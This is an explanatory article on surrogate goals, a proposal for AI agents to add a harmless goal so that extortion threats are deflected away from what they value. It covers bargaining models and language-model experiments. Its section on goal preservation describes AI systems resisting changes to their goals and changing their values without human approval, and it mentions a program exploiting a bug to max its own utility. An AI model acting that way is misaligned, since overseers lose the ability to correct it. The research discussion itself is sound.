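# Why an AI agent might adopt a surrogate goal to deflect threats, and why it would have to care about it

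## Extortion and the idea of a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adds to its existing goals so that threats will target the new goal instead of what the agent already valued. The idea comes from research on conflict between advanced AI systems, but its logic applies to anything that pursues goals and that others might extort, whether a person, a company or a machine. The agent now also wants to prevent an event it was previously indifferent to, in the hope that a party who would have threatened its life or property will threaten to bring about that event instead. If that party carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing that it originally valued.

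### Extortion step by step

In extortion, a threatener uses a threat to demand something from a target. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum (an online forum for AI safety research), describes this as a series of moves. The threatener first either makes a threat or does nothing, which is the default. If threatened, the target either gives the threatener what it demands (a concession) or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat (the execution) or doesn't.

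Whether such an exchange counts as extortion depends on how the two parties rank the outcomes. The threatener must like concession best, since otherwise the threat has no point, and must like execution less than both the default and backing down. The target must prefer the default to both concession and execution. The threat gives the target a reason to concede only if the target also finds execution worse than concession.

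Threats are hard to believe because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, treated this as the threatener's problem, because the victim must find it plausible enough that the threatener would harm itself to punish a refusal. In game-theoretic terms, once the target has refused, a threatener who cares only about this one encounter gains nothing by carrying out the threat. It will therefore back down, and a target who foresees this will refuse, so threats between two such parties are never carried out.

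The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among AI systems gives several reasons why threats might still be carried out. A threatener that expects many future encounters may carry out a threat to protect its reputation. People in experiments reject unfair offers even when this costs them money, and AI systems that keep humans in the loop, or that train in competition with one another, may behave similarly. A threatener may also have committed itself in advance, so that it can no longer back down. If the target has likewise committed itself to refuse, because each side expected the other to yield, the threat is carried out even though neither wanted that. Surrogate goals are a proposal for dealing with this last outcome.

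An offer of trade can look much like a threat, since each party to a negotiation implicitly threatens to walk away. The difference is that a seller who walks away leaves the buyer at the default, as well off as if the two had never met, while a threatener who carries out a threat leaves the target below it. The target would have preferred that the threatener could not make credible threats at all. This test is often hard to apply because people disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that a country may station missiles on its allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Similarly, a photographer who sells an adulterous couple pictures of themselves looks like a blackmailer if the photographer set out to catch them, but less so if they wandered into a shot of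 someone else and the photographer is charging a fee for suppressing it.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, specify that in the threats at issue, the threatener is interested in the harmful act only as a means of pressure. One might therefore hope to interest the threatener in some other act.

### Alice, Bob and the platinum sphere

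*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) explains the idea with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to make money but cares even more about survival. These are her original goals, the ones she had before adding any others, and they are the standard for judging whether adding a goal is wise. Her utility function, U, assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is by those goals. Bob may threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. This is a default threat, a threat to harm the target's original goals unless the target gives something up.

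Before any of this happens, Alice changes what she cares about. She comes to care strongly that nobody brings into existence a sphere of platinum with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Her new utility function is

U′ = U + V,

where V is a large negative number if such a sphere exists and zero if it does not. Bob now has another way to put pressure on her. He can tell her that unless she gives him money he will make the sphere. This is a surrogate threat: a threat to bring about what the surrogate goal disvalues, which does no harm to the original goals. If Bob makes it where he would otherwise have threatened to kill her, deflection has taken place.

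To see the effect of the added term, suppose Alice counts paying Bob as a loss of 10 and her death as a loss of 1,000, and has given the sphere the same weight as her death.

| Outcome | Value by Alice's original goals (U) | Value by her goals after the change (U′) |
|---|---|---|
| Bob makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice concedes, to either threat | −10 | −10 |
| Alice refuses and Bob backs down | 0 | 0 |
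| Alice refuses and Bob kills her | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Alice refuses and Bob makes the sphere | 0 | −1,000 |

The two columns differ only in the last row. Alice uses the right-hand column to decide whether to pay, and in that column the sphere is as bad as death. The left-hand column shows how much she loses by her original standards, which is nothing if Bob makes the sphere.

Bob wants money and has no particular wish to see Alice dead. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if both threats are equally easy for him and equally effective on Alice, he has no reason to prefer either and might still threaten her life. The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the proposal therefore makes the surrogate goal slightly easier to threaten. A threatener who understands the situation then does at least as well with the surrogate threat, whatever the target does.

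Alice deliberately chooses an odd object. Platinum spheres of that exact size do not normally turn up, so she can pursue money and survival as before while nobody is threatening her. The surrogate goal should also have as little as possible to do with her original goals. If Alice had chosen "prevent murder", Bob could have targeted both the surrogate goal and her survival with a single death threat. She also keeps her original goals, so that if a threatener overlooks the change and threatens her life anyway, she still responds.

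Few extorters could credibly threaten to make the platinum sphere in this example, because a solid one of that diameter would weigh nearly 900 kilograms. Baumann recommends a surrogate goal that is about as easy to threaten as the original goal across a wide range of circumstances, and the sphere is best read as a placeholder for a goal of that kind.

### What the change leaves as it was

A surrogate goal does not stop extortion. Alice may still hand over her money when Bob threatens to make the sphere. In a sense she should, because the arrangement depends on her taking the sphere as seriously as her life. Ideally, she responds to threats exactly as she did before the change. She therefore loses money to extortion about as often as she used to, and a malicious extorter may still use that money to become more powerful. Baumann presents the surrogate goal as a remedy for one part of the problem,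 the harm that follows when a target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, and leaves the loss of resources to other measures, which an agent could combine with a surrogate goal.

The value of a surrogate goal depends on how much harm the threatener could otherwise do. If carrying out the threat would be only slightly worse than meeting the demand, a surrogate goal prevents little harm. Baumann is concerned with much worse threats, because he writes about s-risks, or risks of suffering on a very large scale. He imagines an AI system that controls important resources and has learned what humans value. Another AI system trying to extort it might threaten the worst violations of human preferences it could find, such as killing people. Deflecting such threats to a surrogate goal would remove most of the danger, even if the first system kept losing resources to threats.

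People can hardly adopt a surrogate goal on purpose. Baumann doubts that most humans have a utility function at all, let alone one they can edit. He does suggest that a society might instil an arbitrary goal in its next generation, and that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books could count as a surrogate goal standing in for the success of a country or religion. He rightly calls the second suggestion debatable, because nobody seems to have adopted such feelings to deflect threats. AI systems are more realistic candidates, since someone can deliberately design or alter their goals.

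### Where the idea came from

The idea that agents might do better by changing their preferences is older than the term "surrogate goal". The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda credits Raub, who in 1990 discussed "preference adaptation" as a way to bring about cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off when both betray. The idea of using a new preference to deflect threats came later. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of its research on the subject, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016. Baumann, who credits Oesterheld with raising the idea in conversation, published the first post about it in December 2017 and coined the term. In *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev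 and Christiano (2018) named the post one of six winners in the first round of their prize.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, independently considered a similar idea, mainly as protection against a different problem. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines an AI with an exact representation of human values, V, in which an error flips a sign, so that the AI produces whatever humans value least. A possible patch is to give the AI the goal V + W, where W treats the appearance of a certain string of characters on a piece of paper as the worst of all events. A flipped AI would then fill the universe with harmless slips of paper, and anyone who wanted to extort a working AI would threaten to produce the same slips. Yudkowsky rejected the patch because the AI would have a motive to remove W.

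Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later classed surrogate goals as one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they originally bargained. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the theory to parties who can also pay one another or destroy some of their own gains.

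### How an agent comes to have one

Much of this literature takes the point of view of someone who deploys an AI agent. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a business owner whose AI agent makes decisions for the owner. A rival demands that the business leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising if it stays. The owner can instruct the agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on negative advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same expense to itself, and if the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the owner's reputation is unharmed. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour in agents built on language models by instruction, by further training, and by software that first translated a surrogate threat into the corresponding default threat. In each case, the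 designer installs the surrogate goal to protect the designer's own goals, and the agent need not see any point in having it.

An agent can also build a successor that has the surrogate goal. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a surrogate goal as a new goal that an agent designs its successor to care about slightly more than the agent's own goal. The aim is for threats to shift to the new goal while the successor concedes as it otherwise would. The agent's own values need not change, because it can leave its dealings with threateners to a successor that cares about platinum spheres even though the agent does not.

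Alice instead changes herself, so that from then on the sphere really does horrify her. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda allows for both a target that modifies its own goals and a target that acts through a modified representative.

If a designer installs the surrogate goal, it matters little whether the agent could have found the reasons for it by itself, but this does matter when nobody can tell the agent to adopt one. DiGiovanni supposes that AI developers, as a precaution, forbid their system to change its values without human approval, and that a war between AI systems then wipes out humanity. The surviving system could no longer get approval for a surrogate goal, however useful one might be. If the developers had made an exception for such a case, whether the system adopted a surrogate goal would depend on whether it saw reason to.

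The question is whether an agent that expects extortion has good reason to change itself, or to build a changed successor, without anyone telling it to. The reason has to come from its original goals. Once Alice has made the change, she will think it important to prevent the sphere, but she will think so because of the change, so her later view can't be a reason to make it.

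## The argument that a surrogate goal serves the agent's existing goals

An agent can judge a surrogate goal as it would judge any other step, by comparing what it expects with the goal and without it. The case for adoption runs as follows:

1. Others will probably threaten the agent.
2. The agent will refuse some of these threats, and threateners will carry out some of those it refuses, at great cost to its original goals.
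3. If the agent had a surrogate goal, threateners would aim at it most of the threats that they would otherwise aim at the original goals.
4. Having the goal would hardly change how often others threaten the agent, how often it concedes or how much it gives up.
5. The goal would cost the agent little in other respects.
6. Therefore, by its original goals, the agent can expect to do better with the surrogate goal than without it.

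None of the five premises requires the surrogate goal to be valuable in itself, so an agent that is still indifferent to platinum spheres could accept them all and conclude that it should start caring about them. But "most", "hardly" and "little" are matters of degree, so the conclusion follows only if the harm the agent avoids outweighs the extra threats, the larger concessions and the burden of maintaining the surrogate goal.

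### How large the gain is

Let p be the chance that someone threatens the agent, g the chance that it concedes, and e the chance that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal. A concession costs the agent D, and the execution of a default threat does harm H, both measured by its original goals. Without a surrogate goal, the agent's expected loss is

p[gD + (1 − g)eH].

Now let d be the chance of deflection, p′ the chance that someone threatens the agent once it has the surrogate goal, and k the upkeep, meaning whatever the agent spends or forgoes on account of the goal. The expected loss becomes

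p′[gD + (1 − g)eH(1 − d)] + k.

Deflection reduces only the harm from executed threats, so the agent still pays D whenever it concedes.

Suppose the chance of a threat is 0.5, the agent concedes 80% of the time, and threateners carry out half of the threats it refuses. The agent loses 10 units of utility when it concedes and 100 when a threat is carried out. The surrogate goal deflects 90% of threats, and keeping it loses the agent no utility and doesn't change the number of threats.

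| Expected loss from | Without the surrogate goal | With the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 4 | 4 |
| Executed threats | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 9 | 4.5 |

The surrogate goal halves the agent's expected loss, from 9 to 4.5. Even if threats became twice as frequent, so that the agent was certain to face one, the loss would only return to 9. If the upkeep were 1 instead of zero, the goal would still benefit the agent as long as the chance of a threat was above one in nine.

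When p′ equals p, the gain is p(1 − g)eHd − k, so the surrogate goal helps only if bargaining sometimes fails. An agent that always concedes loses 5 with or without the goal, and an agent whose threateners never carry out their threats loses 4 either way.

### Why bargaining would fail

Given the figures above, the agent's refusals look like mistakes. It loses 50 on average when it refuses and 10 when it concedes. An agent that knew this and considered each threat separately would always concede, so it would have no use for a surrogate goal. It would refuse only if it thought the threat had less than a 10% chance of being carried out.

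Refusal can be reasonable, though, when the target cannot tell a bluff from a serious threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows what it would gain or lose by carrying out its threat. It carries out the threat only if it would not lose by doing so, for instance because its reputation would benefit. The target knows only the odds, and concedes if the chance of execution multiplied by the harm exceeds the demand. With a demand of 10 and a harm of 100, a target that correctly puts the chance at 5% refuses, and one time in twenty it suffers the harm although nobody has miscalculated.

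This kind of failure allows only a modest gain. If the target always judges the odds correctly, e can be at most 0.1 among the threats it refuses, and the surrogate goal reduces the loss in the worked example from 5 to 4.1. A 22% rise in the number of threats would cancel that gain. The larger gain in the table requires targets to underestimate threateners, or to refuse for reasons other than the odds in the particular case.

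There are reasons to expect both. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) draws on the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations for why rational states might fight a war that is costly to both: they cannot bind themselves to keep a settlement, they have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton gives less weight to the third, citing Robert Powell's argument that two states that agree on their chances of winning a disputed territory could assign it by a lottery with the same odds instead of fighting. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise divides the causes of failed cooperation into information problems and commitment problems.

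Both kinds of problem arise in extortion. A bluffer sounds just like a threatener who means it, so a target may dismiss a threat it should take seriously. The target also has reason to exaggerate its readiness to refuse, and a threatener that has heard such claims before may not believe it. If the threatener cannot commit to making no further demands, the target has less reason to give in.

Commitments can also clash, when a target that is bound to refuse meets a threatener that is bound to carry out its threat. Clifton compares this to Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each has reason to throw out the steering wheel first, but they crash if both do. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock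 in the demand before they find out that their demands are incompatible. A promise to back down if they clash may not help, since the other side could exploit it by demanding more.

Even very clever agents might not agree on a compromise beforehand, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain. If each player in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will see a coin toss over who swerves as an improvement. Each also has reason to claim to expect this whether or not it does, so asking the players does not reliably reveal what they expect.

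Commitments also bear on the first premise, that others will threaten the agent at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that people will have incentives to build AI systems that can make credible commitments, because these make cooperation easier, and warns that the same ability can enable extortion and brinkmanship. This forecast is about a capability, so it gives no basis for estimating p or e, but it does make it unsafe to assume that either is zero.

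### Why a threatener would choose the surrogate threat

Clifton supports the third premise with a small game between a Threatener and a Target. Threatener can commit to a threat or make none, and Target can commit to conceding or refusing. Target may act through a representative with a surrogate goal, which is slightly easier for Threatener to threaten than Target's original goals. The payoffs are as follows.

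| Outcome | Target's original goals | Representative's goals | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default threat, concession | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Default threat, refusal | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Surrogate threat, concession | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Surrogate threat, refusal | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

Without the surrogate threat, the game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. In one, Threatener threatens and Target concedes. In the other, Target would refuse a threat, and Threatener makes none. If each player plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, Threatener threatens, Target refuses, and they end up with −2 and −10.

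When Threatener can also make the surrogate threat, it gets 5 from either threat if the representative concedes. If the representative refuses, Threatener loses 1.9 with the surrogate threat and 2 with the default threat. The surrogate threat therefore weakly dominates the default threat, meaning that it is never worse for Threatener and sometimes better. If Threatener uses the surrogate threat and bargaining fails, Target loses nothing by its original goals.

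Clifton concludes that a rational threatener would never threaten the original goals. This is a little too strong, because a threatener who is certain that the agent will concede is indifferent between threatening the original goals and threatening the surrogate, and may do either. The exception does little damage to the argument, however. Any doubt about the concession is enough to make the threatener prefer the surrogate, and if the threatener's certainty is justified, the agent will concede and the threat won't be carried out.

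The discount also creates little incentive for new threats. With Clifton's payoffs, a default threat benefits the threatener on average if Target concedes more than 28.6% of the time, and a surrogate threat does so if Target concedes more than 27.5% of the time. Only a target with a concession rate between these figures would attract threats it would not have attracted before.

Clifton acknowledges that the game is a first approximation. It assumes that threats are credible and that Threatener carries out every refused threat, knows the payoffs exactly, and makes one threat at a time. Baumann points out that a threatener who wants the largest possible threat may threaten both death and the platinum sphere, however much Alice cares about the sphere. Baumann therefore proposes a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that larger spheres are worse and a threatener can raise the stakes by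 threatening to make a bigger one.

If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a death threat pressures them as well as her, while a threat to make the sphere pressures only her. A threatener may then prefer the death threat, unless the relatives share her surrogate goal.

Instead of making the surrogate threat easier for the threatener, an agent could make the default threat less rewarding by becoming less likely to give in to threats against its original goals, an option Oesterheld and colleagues mention. But the agent would then lose more if a threatener overlooked the surrogate goal and made a default threat anyway. If the agent in the worked example conceded to default threats half the time instead of 80% of the time, it would lose an average of 30 instead of 18 to each threat that wasn't deflected. Its total loss would be 5.1 instead of 4.5, unless conceding less often also caused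 more threats to be deflected.

### What surer deflection costs

A discount of 0.1 is enough in Clifton's game because Threatener knows exactly what each threat is worth. Baumann published two short models in 2019 that relax this assumption, and in both the discount may have to be much larger.

One of them, Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, concerns a threatener who is unsure how vulnerable each goal is. Vulnerability here covers everything that makes a goal a good target, including how much the agent cares about it, how costly the threat is to carry out and whether third parties would punish the threatener. Let O and S be the threatener's uncertain estimates for the original and surrogate goals, and let U(x) be the value to the threatener of threatening a goal with vulnerability x. It chooses the surrogate threat only if

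E[U(S)] > E[U(O)],

where E denotes the average over what the threatener thinks possible. If the threatener knows both quantities, a marginally more vulnerable surrogate goal will do. If U rises in a straight line, only the averages matter, and again a marginal difference is enough.

A surrogate goal is less likely to deflect threateners who dislike risk, because they probably know much less about it than about the original goals. For example, a threatener knows that Alice wants to live but probably can't be sure how much she minds a platinum sphere. One of Baumann's examples is a threatener with the utility function U(x) = 1 − 1/x, where x is the target's vulnerability. This threatener finds an almost invulnerable target disastrous, and a very vulnerable one hardly better than a fairly vulnerable one. Baumann assumes that the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic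 scale. Suppose the threatener knows the original goals' vulnerability exactly but could easily be wrong about the surrogate goal's by a factor of 2.7 in either direction (a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale). The threatener will then choose the surrogate goal only if it is, on average, more than 2.7 times as vulnerable as the original goals. If the standard deviation is 2, the factor is about 55.

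An agent that made itself so easy to extort would give up a lot. Baumann doesn't claim that real threateners have preferences like these, and a threatener who likes to gamble might even prefer the less certain target. But the example shows that a tiny discount isn't guaranteed to be enough.

The model of private information leads to a similar tradeoff. The threatener knows its own payoff from carrying out each threat, but the agent does not. The threatener makes the surrogate threat if carrying it out has the higher payoff, and the default threat otherwise. The benefit to the agent is the chance that a threat is carried out, multiplied by the harm and by the chance that the surrogate threat has the higher payoff. In the notation above, that is p(1 − g)eHd, the same gain as before.

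A surrogate goal can weaken the agent's bargaining position, because a threatener who loses less by carrying out its threat can hold out for more. Baumann calculates how much more with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that selects the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. Under this rule, the agent's concession grows by half of what the threatener saves by using the surrogate threat, multiplied by a factor α between 0 and 1 for how credible the threat is.

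In Baumann's example, the threatener's payoffs from the two threats vary independently along bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate threat is better for the threatener by μ on average. The agent influences μ through its choice of surrogate goal. Baumann's formulas give these values:

| Average advantage of the surrogate threat (μ) | Chance of deflection | Average increase in the concession, if α = 1 |
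|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

With each step towards certainty, the agent gives up more to deflect fewer additional threats. Moving μ from 0 to 1 deflects another 26% of threats, and the agent gives up an extra 0.32. Moving it from 2 to 3 deflects only another 6%, and the agent gives up an extra 0.48. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an infinitesimal concession would be enough if neither side had private information.

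The loss formula holds D fixed, so it leaves out this drawback. If the surrogate goal in the worked example still deflected 90% of threats but increased the loss from a concession, that loss could rise from 10 to 21.25 before the agent lost as much overall as it did without the goal. For a target that always judges the odds correctly, a rise from 10 to only 12.25 would cancel the whole gain. Baumann accepts that in some circumstances no version of the goal would be worth adopting, but thinks it plausible that the benefit outweighs the drawback where the threatened harm is very large. That seems right as long as bargaining still fails now and then, because H multiplies the benefit but does not appear in Baumann's expression for the drawback.

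### Whether everything else would stay the same

The fourth premise requires the surrogate goal to be roughly threatener-neutral, meaning that threatening the agent remains as attractive as it was before. Baumann warns that a surrogate goal that is too easy to threaten attracts extortion. For example, threatening to make platinum spheres is legal, unlike making death threats. But if the change makes threats less rewarding, threateners might punish the agent for it by attacking its original goals. Neutrality may also not last, since advances in mining could make the spheres cheap to produce. Baumann therefore suggests choosing a surrogate goal whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goals, or even a rule that picks a suitable surrogate goal for each situation.

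The premise also requires the agent's concessions to stay much as they were. DiGiovanni calls this property concession equivalence. An agent has it if, for any demand, it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that is very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. A threatener facing such an agent does better with the surrogate threat and has almost no reason to change its demands. If the threatener doubts that the agent has this property, the agent can make up for the risk by giving the threatener a larger advantage from using the surrogate threat. An agent that felt free to refuse surrogate threats because they could no longer hurt it would not be concession-equivalent, which is one reason an agent may have to actually care about its surrogate goal.

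Oesterheld and colleagues tested how closely language models could meet this standard when someone else gave them the surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a default threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and recorded how often several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, conceded to each. Simply instructing the models to adopt the goal worked poorly. The two concession rates matched far better with further training or with the translation software, which has the model answer the translated threat in a fresh context. These are older models following other people's instructions, so the results bear on whether an agent can keep its concessions the same, not on whether it would choose the goal.

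The same experiments give some idea of upkeep, the subject of the fifth premise. The researchers also gave the models 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to see whether the models would now go out of their way to save it. Behaviour shifted by roughly 1% to 5% with the translation method, depending on the model, and by about 9% in the trained models. It shifted by more than 10% in models that had only the plain instruction and answered without reasoning step by step. The trained models were the best at matching concessions, so matching concessions well does not guarantee low upkeep.

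An agent can spend fewer resources on a surrogate goal by choosing something rare, as Alice does. Baumann also describes a dormant surrogate goal, which takes effect only when someone makes a threat. With this kind of goal, Alice would mind a sphere that Bob made to punish her but not one that appeared by chance. She would then need a reliable way to tell threats from offers of trade.

Very low upkeep can make a surrogate goal hard to believe. Others learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does, and an agent that often takes trouble to avoid death gives good evidence that it wants to live. If it never puts any resources into its surrogate goal, threateners may not believe it has the goal and may threaten its life after all. The agent may therefore have to accept a higher k to get a higher d. In the worked example, it could use up to 4.5 to make the goal believable before the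 gain was gone. It could avoid this if others could inspect its goals directly, as Baumann hopes will be possible with advanced AI systems.

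## Why an agent that protects its goals might still change them

An agent has a general reason to keep its current goals, even when a particular change looks good. It has to judge any change by those goals, and a future self with different ones will usually serve them worse. For this reason, some of the best-known writing on advanced AI predicts that capable systems will guard their goals against almost any change, and adopting a surrogate goal is such a change.

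*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that nearly all systems able to improve themselves will protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it destroys what it used to value. A milder change can also be unwelcome. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess-playing robot that resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Alice's case is similar to the robot's because she keeps her original goals but adds another that can compete with them.

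Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this motive goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals, the things it values for their own sake, if it still has those goals later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which an agent should revise whenever it finds a better means to its ends. For software, Bostrom considers preserving final goals even more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to keep any particular copy running, as long as some copy continues to pursue its goals.

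This is a serious objection in Alice's case. In the figures used earlier, she came to mind the sphere exactly as much as her own death, counting each as a loss of 1,000. Suppose a metalworks is about to cast such a sphere by accident, and she can stop it only by taking a 90% risk of dying. After the change she will take the risk, because a 90% chance of losing 1,000 is better than losing 1,000 for certain, even though stopping the sphere does nothing for her original goals.

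### A proof that some agents keep their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument into a theorem. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the utility function that will guide its next step, then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes. It can switch to any utility function at any time, so only its own judgement can stop it from doing so. The paper measures the agent's success by the utility function it started with.

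Whether such an agent changes its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it does best by adopting one that gives everything the top score. For example, a chess-playing program might find a bug that lets it set its own utility permanently to 1, after which it no longer needs to win. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but does not foresee that changing it would alter its later behaviour. It is therefore indifferent to such changes and may make a disastrous one by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but does foresee how it would behave after a change. A realistic chess program would not exploit the bug, because it would win fewer games if every result satisfied it equally.

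The theorem concerns realistic agents. If such an agent starts out choosing optimally, then however it modifies itself, each later action will be as good by its original utility function as the one its original self would have chosen. It might rewrite itself to compute faster, but it won't make a change that leads to worse results by its original goals.

An agent that adopts a surrogate goal for the reasons given in the previous section is realistic in this sense, because it judges the change by its original goals and foresees that it will later make concessions to prevent a platinum sphere. A hedonistic agent would have no use for a surrogate goal. In Alice's new utility function, U′ = U + V, the added term is never above zero, so the change can only make the world look worse to her.

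The theorem therefore seems to rule surrogate goals out, and only the proof shows why it doesn't. Suppose a realistic agent is considering a successor that would act worse than its present self after some percept and no better after any other. Every percept has some chance of occurring, so the successor does worse on average and the agent rejects it. This last step works only if each percept is as likely with the successor as without it. Everitt and colleagues assume exactly that:

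ρ(e | history including self-modifications) = ρ(e | history without them),

where ρ is the probability that the agent assigns to observing the percept e. They describe the assumption as mainly technical, and as reasonable for an agent whose internals are secure enough that its observations can't depend on changes to them.

A threatener who can see the agent's goals breaks this assumption, because the agent's goals affect which threat it will hear. The earlier worked example, in which the surrogate goal deflected 90% of threats, shows how much this matters. Measured by the original goals, the losses per threat are:

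| | Loss from a default threat | Loss from a surrogate threat | Share of threats that are surrogate threats | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goals only | 18 | 0 | 0% | 18 |
| Surrogate goal added | 18 | 8 | 90% | 9 |

Whichever threat it hears, the unchanged agent does at least as well as the changed one. It would ignore a threat to make a sphere, while the changed agent often pays. If the odds of each threat were fixed, the agent should therefore keep its original goals, as the theorem implies. But nobody threatens to make spheres if the agent doesn't mind them, so the unchanged agent always hears the worse threat. Adding the surrogate goal makes the agent respond worse to threats but also makes the threats it hears less harmful, and in this example the second effect is larger.

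### The exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allow

Omohundro and Bostrom both noticed that others may react to an agent's goals. Omohundro's talk lists three circumstances in which an agent would want to change its utility function. Two don't involve other agents: the utility function might refer to itself, or it might take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting parts it will never use. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent can add a term that values retribution against anyone who harms it, even to its own detriment, and then reveal this to a potential attacker. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) quotes the passage in which Omohundro adds, in his paper, that the opponent has to believe the revelation.

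Revenge wastes resources by the agent's original goals. The agent gains only because the attacker sees the new term and stays away. Alice reasons the same way. She adds a term that is worthless by her original goals so that Bob will see it and do something less harmful than he otherwise would. If Omohundro's exception is sound, it also covers surrogate goals, because it requires only that an opponent's behaviour depend on what the opponent can see of the agent's goals.

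Bostrom allows a similar exception under the heading of social signalling. An agent may miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side. It could make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Bostrom also notes that others may have preferences about an agent's goals, which gives the agent a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives examples, such as a defeated military system that accepts new goals because its conqueror would otherwise destroy it. Bob doesn't demand that Alice change her goals, because he doesn't care what she values as long as he can use it to get her money.

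Miller and colleagues ask why an agent would need to change its goals instead of just behaving as if it had. If the behaviour that is best for the new goals also serves the old ones better, an agent with the old goals should already have chosen it. They answer that changing the goals can be part of the best behaviour, because others respond to the change itself. In their example, a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions will shoot unless the victim's has changed, and no other action by the victim will help.

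In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent could act as if it had a new goal without actually adopting it. The agent might believe its choices are evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, and so might consider becoming altruistic towards them. It could get the same result by acting altruistically each time, because the result depends on how it acts and nobody is inspecting its goals.

Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent will usually want to change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its present one, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent that faces extortion clearly meets the second condition and, as argued in the previous section, can meet the first. The third is harder to meet, and it matters because preferences that opponents cannot observe would not influence them.

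One of their cases comes very close to a surrogate goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet hostile agents, so it visibly makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips. This is more ambitious than Alice's plan, because what the enemies do to hurt the AI serves its original goal, whereas the sphere is merely harmless. It is also more fragile, because an enemy who wanted to thwart the original goal, and who understood why the AI had changed, would not make green paperclips. An extorter who understands Alice's motives has no such reason to avoid the sphere, because he wants her money and the sphere is as good a way to get it.

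Omohundro calls such exceptions "odd cases", but Miller and colleagues believe an AI would benefit from changing its utility function in a vast number of situations. On their account, an AI far more powerful than anything around it has little reason to change its goals, since it need not worry about how others treat it. One that faces a few powerful rivals will probably make some changes. Where competition is so fierce that any small disadvantage is fatal, AIs may give up almost everything they originally valued. Extortion requires someone who can credibly do harm, so an agent with a use for a surrogate goal has less reason to leave its goals alone than an AI that need not worry about others.

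Making one exception can lead to others, however. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that values only paperclips and another that values only thumbtacks. They form an alliance in which each values both objects equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip. The first AI now hates paperclips, though it approved both changes by the goals it had at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have built into the first change a refusal to make any later change that was worse by its original goals. Alice would need a similar safeguard, because once she minds spheres as much as death, she might accept a further change that protected her from spheres but led to her death.

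### Older arguments for changing one's own motives

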